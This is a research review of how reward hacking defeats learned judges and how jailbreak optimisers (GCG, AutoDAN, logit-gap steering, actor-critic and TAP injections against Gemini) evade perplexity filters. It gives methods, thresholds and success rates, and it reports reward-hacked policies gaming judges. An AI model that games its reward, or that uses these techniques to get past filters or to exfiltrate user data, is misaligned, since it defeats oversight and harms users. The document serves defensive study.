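# Can an optimiser get past perplexity filters and out-of-distribution detectors?

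## What is a distributional penalty, and why attach one to a learned judge?

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns unusually low probability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs of any kind, such as images or sentences, that seem to come from a different source than a model's training data. Both are meant to catch inputs on which a model is likely to err. Researchers have also proposed using such detectors in AI training to protect a learned judge, which is a model trained to predict human approval. The detectors would apply a distributional penalty, which lowers the judge's score for outputs that look unlike some reference data, or vetoes those outputs.

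Developers use learned judges because many tasks have no answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. Developers usually assume that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so an answer that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. A training algorithm then adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. Some developers use a language model as the grader instead of a purpose-built reward model.

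### Where a judge goes wrong

A judge is most accurate on material like its training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries and found that it picked the summary people preferred 72.3% of the time. When they translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German, accuracy fell to 65.7% on average. They also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random. When they changed only a small share of the words, the model's accuracy dropped faster than its confidence, so its confidence gave too little warning that it had become less reliable.

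Much smaller changes can also reduce a reward model's accuracy. In a standard benchmark for reward models, every correct maths answer is in a typeset box and every wrong one follows a plain heading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

Nobody in those tests was searching for the judge's mistakes. Optimisation makes matters worse, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains why in statistical terms. Let u(x) be the true quality of an output x, r(x) the judge's score, and e(x) = r(x) − u(x) the amount by which the judge overrates it. An optimiser picks outputs with high r(x), which equals u(x) + e(x). If a thousand answers are equally good and the judge's errors average zero, the optimiser picks the answer that the judge overrates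 most. Good average accuracy therefore gives little assurance about the output that optimisation selects.

A second difficulty is that the policy changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and then has to score answers from a policy that resembles the starting one less and less. More comparisons of the old answers may not help. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the model that best fits the old answers in general differs from the one that best fits the new answers, even with unlimited data.

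The result is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the judge without the quality the score is meant to measure. An early case appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which reproduces an experiment on Atari games. The experimenters froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

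Recent systems show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a counsellor, using a judge built from psychologists' preferences. The judge's score kept climbing, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On creative writing, the outside score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that opens with "Okay" is ordinary and harmless, so the repetition is hard to detect for any safeguard that inspects outputs one at a time.

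Routine checks can miss the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that, in robot training, failures involving the wrong object increased alongside the task success rate, while the reward model still separated successes from failures overall. A developer who tracked only the success rate and that overall separation would not have noticed the increase in wrong-object failures.

However, this failure is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge adjusted so that its scores match the real chance that an answer is right. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This shows that a judge can avoid overrating answers on average while the policy changes, but the run was short and used a small model on questions with an answer key, so it provides little evidence about counselling or fiction.

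### The penalty and the veto

If the judge errs mainly on unfamiliar outputs, an obvious remedy is to make unfamiliarity expensive. Let a(x) be an anomaly score, a number meant to rise as x looks less like the reference data. The first version of the remedy is a deduction:

maximise r(x) − λ·a(x)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the number of points of approval subtracted for each unit of strangeness. The second version is a veto, which rejects any x with a(x) above a threshold T before the x with the highest r(x) is chosen from the rest.

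*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that an agent should defer to a human or act cautiously on inputs that do not resemble the training data. It also notes that blocking an action has an advantage over penalising it, because a larger reward later can outweigh the penalty.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) subtract a multiple of an anomaly score from the reward. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an output lies from the average of the reference outputs and gives extra weight to directions in which the reference outputs hardly vary. They also flag an output as a probable hack when a distance that large would arise by chance less than, say, 1% of the time. They measure the distance inside a compressed representation that their reward model learns. The choice of representation matters, because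 hacked answers stood out in this one, but Miao and colleagues did not see the same pattern in the internal features of a standard reward model.

A close relative penalises the judge's own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model to produce a range of plausible scores and subtracted a measure of its uncertainty from the reward. Training went on improving the policy for longer before quality declined. They also tested a common alternative, which is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Five such models reported about the same uncertainty on familiar chat as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. An anomaly score of that sort would have nothing to penalise. (The most widely used relative, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from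 those of a reference policy.)

An invented example with three competing candidate answers shows what the deduction can do. In practice, nobody could see the column for true quality.

| Output | True quality | Judge's score r | Anomaly score a | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, sound answer | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | **5** |
| Unusual, excellent answer | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | **6** | 4 |
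| Gibberish the judge overrates | 0 | 10 | 9 | **10** | 5.5 | 1 |

With no penalty, the gibberish wins. Once λ passes 0.4, the excellent answer overtakes it, and above about 0.67 the plain answer beats both because the excellent answer is penalised for being unusual. If λ is high enough, the judge's score hardly matters and the optimiser produces whatever looks most like the reference data. The veto involves the same trade-off, since a threshold of 5 removes only the gibberish but a threshold of 3 also removes the excellent answer.

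Now change one number. Suppose the optimiser finds a worthless output that still scores 10 with the judge but reads like ordinary prose, so that its anomaly score is 1 instead of 9. Its penalised score is 10 − λ, against 6 − λ for the plain answer. It wins by four points at every value of λ, and any threshold that admits the plain answer admits it too. In general a bad output b beats a good output g whenever

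r(b) − r(g) > λ·(a(b) − a(g))

If b looks no stranger than g, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no setting of λ can make up for the judge's mistake. The penalty therefore works only if the outputs a judge badly overrates also look strange. Whether this remains true when an optimiser selects the outputs is an empirical question.

### How to measure a detector

For text, the best-known anomaly score is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

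perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Fluent, predictable prose scores low and random characters score high.

However, averaging can hide a short run of improbable tokens in an otherwise ordinary text. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, 90 each have a probability of one in ten and the other 10, all in a row, each have a probability of one in ten thousand. The perplexity of the whole text is only about 20. Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and using the highest score. A window containing only the 10 improbable tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

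A score becomes a filter once somebody picks a threshold, and any threshold will misclassify some inputs. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that all of them passed. When they ran the filter on everyday instructions, it flagged 6.3% of them, averaged over five language models, and the windowed version flagged 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to about 16% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one ordinary request in ten. In training, the corresponding mistake is to penalise good answers, like the excellent but unusual one in the table.

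Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input higher than a random ordinary one. If three ordinary inputs score 1, 2 and 5 and two anomalous ones score 4 and 9, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score ordinary inputs higher than anomalous ones.

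A detector with a middling AUROC can still be a poor filter. LeVine and colleagues also built a simple detector that used only their reward model's own scores and reached an AUROC of about 0.73 on the translated summaries. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified about 71% of the other.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. To succeed, an attempt must pass the filter and still work as an attack. An attack that passes the filter nine times in ten may still have a success rate of zero if the changes that made it look ordinary also made it useless, so a pass rate should be reported with a success rate.

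### Static and adaptive attacks

All these figures depend on what the inputs were designed to do. In a static attack, somebody optimises the input against an unprotected model, and the defender then checks whether the filter catches it. An adaptive attacker builds or optimises the input with the defence in mind. Jain and colleagues describe a simple adaptive attack that minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for making the model comply and one for keeping perplexity low.

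That sum has the same structure as r(x) − λ·a(x). Training a policy on a penalised reward pushes it towards outputs that get a high score from the judge and a low anomaly score from the detector, which is what an adaptive attacker optimises for. Once the penalty is part of the training objective, the optimisation is adaptive even if nobody intends an attack, so results from static attacks are a poor guide to it.

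The attacker's level of access also matters. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model and the detector, including their internal parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input would help most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only their answers. For commercial systems, Jain and colleagues prefer an intermediate case, gray-box access, in which key parts of the defence stay secret. Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the black-box case because the algorithm needs only a score for each output, but it receives many scores. The runs by Baldo and colleagues used 200 steps of 512 replies each, or about 100,000 scored outputs, while the attack that Jain and colleagues tested was allowed 513,000 model evaluations.

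### Evidence from jailbreaks and images

So far, few studies have directly tested distributional penalties in training. Researchers have run optimisers against anomaly detectors far more often in two neighbouring fields. One is the study of jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are suffix attacks, which append an optimised string to the request, and perplexity filters were an early defence against them.

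The other field is image recognition, where *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on OOD detectors. It defines a detector as a function that returns 1 for an input from the training distribution and 0 for anything else. A robust detector must return the same answer after any change to the input smaller than a fixed limit. Attackers use the standard methods for fooling image classifiers, but they follow the gradient of the detector's anomaly score (the direction in which it changes fastest) instead of the gradient of the classifier's error. They can make an out-of-distribution image look in-distribution, or the reverse. The first is the dangerous case for a distributional penalty.

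Neither field matches the training problem exactly. A jailbreaker needs only one input that works, whereas training shifts the whole range of what a policy writes. An image attacker can make only slight changes to a given picture, while a policy can write any text. Text is also much harder to optimise than images, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Jain and colleagues estimated that the leading text attack of 2023 needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, and they suspected that simple filters might work better for language than they had for vision.

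## Why did perplexity filters stop the first optimised suffixes?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an optimiser for suffix attacks. Most of the suffixes GCG found were gibberish, and before the end of the year two groups had shown that a perplexity filter could catch nearly all of them.

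### An objective with no term for fluency

GCG needs white-box access to at least one model. The attacker picks a harmful request and a target, which is an opening line in which the model agrees and restates the request. The optimiser then looks for the suffix s that minimises

L_target(s) = −log p(target | request, s)

This loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The objective does not specify the rest of the answer, because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

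GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would lower the loss, tests a sample of them by running the model, keeps the best and repeats. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, it also worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial models whose parameters the attackers could not see. Out of 388 requests, at least one of a handful of suffixes worked on 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2.

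GCG's loss does not depend on whether the suffix reads like language, which *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives as the reason the suffixes have no clear meaning. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If fluent English leaves about 20 plausible choices for each token, only about 10²⁶ of those strings are fluent, or one in 10⁶⁴, so a search that ignores fluency is very unlikely to end on one. Even so, some of GCG's suffixes contained legible fragments that roughly asked for the opening line in the target.

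Earlier attacks on language models usually kept their text readable. Zou and colleagues suggest that this was because researchers were mostly attacking text classifiers. Fooling a classifier means little if the attack turns the text into junk, so the attacker had to preserve the original meaning. A jailbreaker can add any text, because none would make it right for the model to answer a harmful request. This freedom made GCG's suffixes easier to find but also easy to detect. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) later measured GCG suffixes without their requests and found a median perplexity of 29,885 on three Qwen models, or a probability of about one in 30,000 per token.

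### Perplexity and prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG's published code to generate 1,407 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A few prompts still ended in the repeated punctuation that the search started from. These scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, but they did not work as attacks. All the others scored above 200.

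For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts. A perplexity threshold of about 1,000 gave the best F2 score, 87.2%. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and gives more weight to the share of attacks caught.

No threshold cleanly separated attacks from ordinary prompts, since some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. In a short text, one unusual token can dominate the average. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), misspelling the last word of "This film is good" as "goodd" raises the sentence's GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045, which is high enough for the filter to flag it.

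GCG prompts are longer, because the attacker adds the suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The F2 score rose to 94.2%, and the classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set.

Alon and Kamfonas's method missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which came from a public collection of prompts meant to jailbreak GPT-4 and had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text. They acknowledged this limitation and warned that the method would not help against machine-made attacks with the same perplexity as human writing. They also pointed to a 2020 project that had already minimised perplexity when attacking other kinds of language software.

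### Finding a short suffix in a longer prompt

Jain and colleagues tested both plain and windowed perplexity. The difference matters when a short suffix follows a fluent request. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, and the suffix has five tokens, each with a probability of 1/20,000. The perplexity of the whole text is

(20²⁰ × 20,000⁵)^(1/25) ≈ 80

When a five-token suffix follows 20 ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole text is lower than that of "This film is good". A five-token window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of 20,000. Using 95 ordinary tokens instead of 20 would lower the whole-text perplexity to about 28, making the suffix even harder for a whole-text filter to detect, but would not change the windowed perplexity.

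Window length also matters. A ten-token window containing the five suffix tokens and five ordinary ones has a perplexity of only about 630. A window much longer than the suffix therefore brings back some of the dilution that windowing was meant to remove.

Jain and colleagues tested filters with ten-token windows on five chat models, each with six or seven billion parameters. Each model supplied the probabilities for its own filter. The attackers had optimised the 20-token suffixes against two of the five models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the results as percentages.

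| Model | Attack success with no filter | Attacks passing plain filter | Attacks passing windowed filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, plain | Ordinary prompts flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

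Almost no attack passed either filter. The attack rarely worked on ChatGLM and MPT even without a filter, so the results for Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco are more informative.

The average false positive rates of 6% to 9% probably arose because everyday instructions are more varied than the harmful requests used to set the thresholds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same difficulty with code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Jain and colleagues suggested that developers could pass flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. Researchers were still using the ten-token window two years later, in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

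### An attack that also aims for low perplexity

These tests were all static. Zou and colleagues expected detectors to do badly once attackers took them into account. They wrote that such detectors had "universally failed" in image recognition, because attacking the model and the detector together was no harder than attacking the model alone.

For text, Jain and colleagues gave GCG the weighted sum described earlier:

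L = (1 − α)·L_target + α·L_ppl

The weight on low perplexity is α. At α = 0 this is the original attack, and at α = 1 only fluency counts.

With 20-token suffixes and α = 0.1, nearly all attacks passed the plain filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But requests with the suffix succeeded only about as often as the same requests without it, and a larger α reduced success further. Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimiser could not achieve low perplexity and a jailbreak at the same time, whereas they would have expected an image attack to achieve both quickly.

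One plausible explanation is that GCG changes one token at a time. Replacing one word in a fluent phrase usually makes it less fluent, even if changing two or three words together would produce another fluent phrase. A search that keeps only immediate improvements can therefore get stuck.

Shorter suffixes make the result less clear. The following figures are all for α = 0.1.

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share passing the ten-token windowed filter |
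|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The ten-token suffix was both more effective and harder to detect than the other two. If passing the filter and succeeding were independent, about 17% of attempts with it would have done both, but the two rates alone are compatible with any combined figure from 0 to 32%. Some of the successes would have happened without a suffix, because Guanaco complied with 31% of the harmful requests when nobody attacked it, and Vicuna with 5%. Still, the statement that the attack had lost its effect applies to the 20-token version, and changing the length restored part of the effectiveness that the filter had removed.

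### A strong filter or a weak optimiser?

GCG may have struggled because very few fluent suffixes can jailbreak a model. If so, the filter removes most of what an attacker could use. The other possibility is that many such suffixes exist and GCG was too weak to find them, in which case a better search would get past the filter.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had examined a similar question a few months earlier. The text attacks available then mostly failed against chat models, and it was unclear whether the models were robust or the attacks were poor. To find out, the researchers used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare token, then gave two optimisers the same problems, all of which were now known to have solutions. The better optimiser solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. An optimiser's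 failure was therefore weak evidence that no successful input existed.

GCG soon confirmed this for the models themselves. The earlier attacks had made Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% of attempts, while GCG made it comply with nearly all harmful requests. The two tasks differed, but the gap in success rates is large enough to suggest that Vicuna had seemed robust mostly because the earlier attacks were weak.

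The human-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas collected offer similar evidence about the filter. If the jailbreaks worked as claimed, prompts that were both fluent and effective already existed in 2023, and GCG had not found any. This evidence is limited because people wrote the prompts for GPT-4 and didn't have to fit them into a short suffix, and because Alon and Kamfonas classified them by purpose without testing whether they succeeded.

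Jain and colleagues argued that even a beatable defence is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs, especially when the attacker cannot inspect the detector. Text attacks already required a lot of computation, so even a modest increase might have put them out of reach for many attackers. A more efficient search would undermine this argument.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (October 2023) warned that the field could repeat a mistake from image recognition, where defences had often looked strong because researchers tested them badly. Later adaptive attacks overturned the optimistic reading of the 2023 results, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a constraint that attacks have to satisfy in practice. Progress on GCG-style search was less decisive. In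 *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still called gradient-based text attacks unreliable and recommended other methods. By 2026, however, there were more than 30 GCG-style attacks, which *Claudini* (2026) used as a starting point for an AI agent that designs new ones.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They wrote that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They thought the most important open question was whether anyone could develop a much more effective optimiser for discrete text, which would make language models about as hard to defend as image classifiers.

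## How do fluent attacks pass a perplexity filter?

GCG, the attack behind the gibberish suffixes, searched among all possible strings for one that worked. Adding a perplexity term to that search did little to make its results both fluent and effective. Later attacks instead search only among texts to which a language model already gives a high probability.

Fluent strings are a tiny share of all strings, but by the earlier estimate there are about 10²⁶ of them at a length of 20 tokens. If only one in a billion of these made a model comply with a harmful request, there would still be about 10¹⁷ that an attacker could search for, with about the same perplexity as other fluent text.

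Some attackers keep their text fluent by adding a likelihood term to the objective. Others let a language model propose the candidates, or reword requests in the style of human jailbreaks.

### A likelihood term in the objective

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, pursued the same two aims that Jain and colleagues had combined, compliance and low perplexity. The difference is that their white-box attack builds the suffix from left to right, one token at a time. (An unrelated attack that uses a genetic algorithm has the same name.) If s is the suffix so far, each candidate x for the next token gets the score

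w·log p(target | request, s, x) + log p(x | request, s)

The first term is high when the model is likely to begin its answer with the attacker's target. The second is high when x continues the text naturally. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why earlier searches rarely found readable text. First, changing an early word in a finished sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it, whereas changing one pixel hardly affects a picture. Second, the number of natural continuations varies from one point in a text to the next. Many words can follow "by", but almost the only natural continuation of "by inject" is "ing".

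Adding the two terms accounts for this uneven freedom. Suppose one token scores 3 units higher than another on the compliance term. The optimiser picks that token if the two are about equally natural, but picks the other if it scores 8 units higher on the likelihood term, which makes it about 3,000 times as probable. The optimiser therefore chooses tokens for compliance where the language leaves a choice and follows ordinary usage where it does not.

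Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 25 new ones. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to measure the suffix's perplexity, given the request before it. They set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. The table shows success rates as percentages, first without the filter and then with it.

| Attacked model | No suffix | GCG | GCG with a perplexity term | AutoDAN |
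|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4 | 96.4 → 0 | 86.9 → 21.1 | 88.0 → 88.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 28 | 96.0 → 0 | 87.2 → 69.6 | 89.3 → 89.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 84 | 100 → 0 | 94.0 → 78.7 | 95.5 → 95.5 |

The filter did not lower AutoDAN's success rate. AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna had a perplexity of about 12, compared with 126 for the median user prompt. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

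The results on Vicuna are the clearest evidence, because Pythia complied with most requests even without a suffix. The success rates are somewhat too high, since any reply that did not open with a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. Zhu and colleagues labelled replies by hand and found that this method overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

The choice of scoring model also helped the attacker, because the likelihood term came from Vicuna-7B and the scoring model was a larger one from the same family. But suffixes built with Guanaco and Pythia still had perplexities of 42 and 63, well below that of the median user prompt.

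A penalty based on perplexity would therefore be smaller for these suffixes than for a typical user prompt, so increasing its weight λ would favour the attack.

The fluent suffixes also transferred to other models better than GCG's did. Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone, then tested them on commercial models with built-in content filters. AutoDAN's suffixes obtained harmful replies in 58.9% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 28.9% on GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and 0% for GCG's. Many of AutoDAN's suffixes resembled jailbreaks written by people, for example by moving the request into a fictional setting, although the objective rewarded only compliance and likelihood.

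### A language model that proposes the candidates

An attacker doesn't need the likelihood term if a language model writes the candidates, because its text is usually fluent. The optimiser then only has to choose and refine candidates.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* compares attacks of this kind with an unreadable one. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model retrieves for its user, such as an email. Here the hidden text had to make Gemini send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The researchers at Google DeepMind used three optimisers:

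- Beam Search adds random tokens to a readable instruction and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.
- Actor Critic has one language model draft the hidden text and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will obey.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) also produces readable text, but it needs only Gemini's replies.

The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless emails. It then detected 75% of the Beam Search texts written for Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 69% of those written for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the Actor Critic or TAP texts.

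Some Beam Search texts probably escaped because the readable instruction diluted the random tokens. A 20-token window worked best of the lengths the researchers compared, detecting about 90% of the texts at the same false positive rate.

The unreadable attack, Beam Search, still succeeded despite its high detection rate. On Gemini 2.0, with the filter again set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best Beam Search text succeeded in 97.8% of test conversations, compared with 99.8% for the best TAP text and 65.4% for the best Actor Critic text. The detection rate is the share of all an optimiser's texts that the filter catches, but an attacker needs only one to get through. If a filter catches 75% of texts and an attacker makes ten, the chance of catching all ten is only about 6%, assuming each is caught or missed independently.

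The researchers also ran the three optimisers against Gemini 2.0 with the filter in place. Actor Critic's success rate rose to 75.0%, while Beam Search's fell to 68.0% and TAP's to 62.4%. The researchers suspect that a defended model sometimes gives an optimiser a poor signal while remaining open to attack. The earlier Beam Search and TAP texts support this, since they still got past the same filter and nearly always worked.

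The attacked model can also supply the candidates itself. *Logit-Gap Steering* describes a search among tokens that the model already considers plausible after a harmful request. The objective concerns only the first token of the reply. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The search looks for a suffix that satisfies

ℓ_refuse − ℓ_agree ≤ 0

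where ℓ_refuse is the highest logit among tokens that open a refusal and ℓ_agree is the highest among tokens that open an agreement.

The median perplexity of 23 comes from five of the resulting suffixes, and the GCG median of 29,885 comes from three. These samples are small, but they do not overlap. The highest of the five scored 42, and the lowest of the three scored 18,204. Variants of the search with no fluency constraint produced suffixes with perplexities of 720 and 3,086, so plausible candidate tokens do not guarantee a plausible text, because tokens that are each likely after the request may be unlikely after one another.

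Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu, who devised the method, then tested it against a filter that scored the perplexity of the whole prompt, with a threshold of 1,000. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight suffixes worked. Averaged over 13 models, the filter reduced their method's success rate from 76.9% to 76.0% and GCG's from 64.7% to 1.0%. Without a filter, a single suffix of either kind worked about 31% of the time, but the fluent suffixes tended to fail on different requests from one another, so trying eight of them helped more than trying eight GCG suffixes.

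A more recent method got less of its text past a filter. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that cause extremely long replies, which waste computation but need not contain anything harmful. The older version of the attack searches over lists of random numbers and converts each list into tokens by a fixed random rule. Many of the resulting prompts are strings of characters from rare scripts. Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced the rule with a diffusion language model, which turns random noise into text in gradual steps. The search stayed the same and needed only the length of each reply.

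The new prompts still triggered replies of at least 20,000 tokens on nine of the ten models tested, although such replies became rarer on five of the ten. Selecting for long replies did not make the prompts less like ordinary language. On four of six models, the successful prompts had perplexities 33% to 54% lower than the search's starting prompts, after adjusting for length.

Al-Lawati and colleagues calibrated their filter on 735 real user prompts of similar length. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 67.9% of the new version's successful prompts, so about a third passed. At 5%, it flagged 94.2%. It flagged all of the older version's successful prompts at both settings. The new prompts were in English, though often broken, with invented product names and sentences that stopped midway.

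### Rewording in a human style

People can write fluent jailbreaks without an optimiser. They place the request in a story, give the model a persona or describe a hypothetical situation. The harmful part is then the meaning of the whole text, so a filter has no odd string to find.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and their own writing. They ran each prompt on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, behind a filter with ten-token windows, at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, and 346 were successful jailbreaks.

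The 3,000 records provide less evidence about the filter than their number suggests. A perplexity filter scores only the prompt, so sending the same prompt to six models doesn't test detection six times. In effect, Pratap and colleagues tested 100 prompts at five thresholds. They also don't name the scoring model or report a false positive rate. A filter too insensitive to flag anything would also have produced zero detections.

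Still, the result agrees with that of Alon and Kamfonas, whose classifier also missed every human-written jailbreak. Nobody had optimised the prompts against the filter in either case. Pratap and colleagues call these misses a failure of deployment rather than design, because the filter was built to catch a different kind of attack.

The prompts produced harmful replies much less reliably. Granite 4.1 accounted for 260 of the 346 successes, and two of the six models never complied.

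### Why the figures differ

The studies used the word "filter" for quite different tests.

| Attack | Text scored | Scoring model | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B | Suffix alone | Vicuna-13B | 10% | Success stayed at 88.0% |
| Actor Critic and TAP on Gemini 1.5 | Retrieved email | Not named | 1% | No attacks detected |
| Likely-token suffixes | Whole prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Not reported | Success fell from 76.9% to 76.0% |
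| Human-style prompts | Ten-token windows | Not named | Not reported | No prompts flagged |
| Diffusion-model prompts | Whole prompt, per character | Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 67.9% of successful prompts flagged |

A lenient threshold can make an attack look more fluent than it is, because text doesn't have to be fluent to pass. In Li and Liu's tests, the filter only reduced the success rate of suffixes that began with random characters from 54.4% to 52.7%. One string of random characters had a perplexity of 871 on its own, already below the threshold of 1,000, and adding the request lowers the perplexity further.

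*Logit-Gap Steering* suggests that a filter might catch more attacks if it scored only the suffix. But AutoDAN passed such a filter, and in practice a defender does not know where the suffix begins.

Alon and Kamfonas had also chosen the threshold of 1,000 for a different scoring model, GPT-2. Li and Liu's main test used Llama-3.2-1B. When they repeated the test with GPT-2, GCG's success rate under the filter rose from 1.0% to 13.9%, while the fluent suffixes' rate barely changed, at 76.4%. The strictness of a fixed threshold depends on the scoring model, so a false positive rate is a better basis for comparing filters.

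Al-Lawati and colleagues measured perplexity per character instead of per token, dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters. The median was 1.9 for real prompts, 3.6 for the diffusion model's successful prompts and 38,000 for the older version's. If a token averages four characters, 1.9 per character corresponds to about 13 per token and 3.6 to about 168. A prompt at 168 is clearly unusual beside real ones at 13, but it would easily pass a filter with a threshold of 884 or 1,000.

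The change of unit reverses which of the two kinds of prompt has the lower perplexity. Measured per token, the older version's successful prompts had median perplexities of 40 to 65, depending on the attacked model, while the diffusion model's had 95 to 286. A tokeniser may split one rare character into several tokens, and once the first is known the others are easy to predict. These predictable tokens lower the average, so a string of rare characters can have a lower perplexity per token than broken English.

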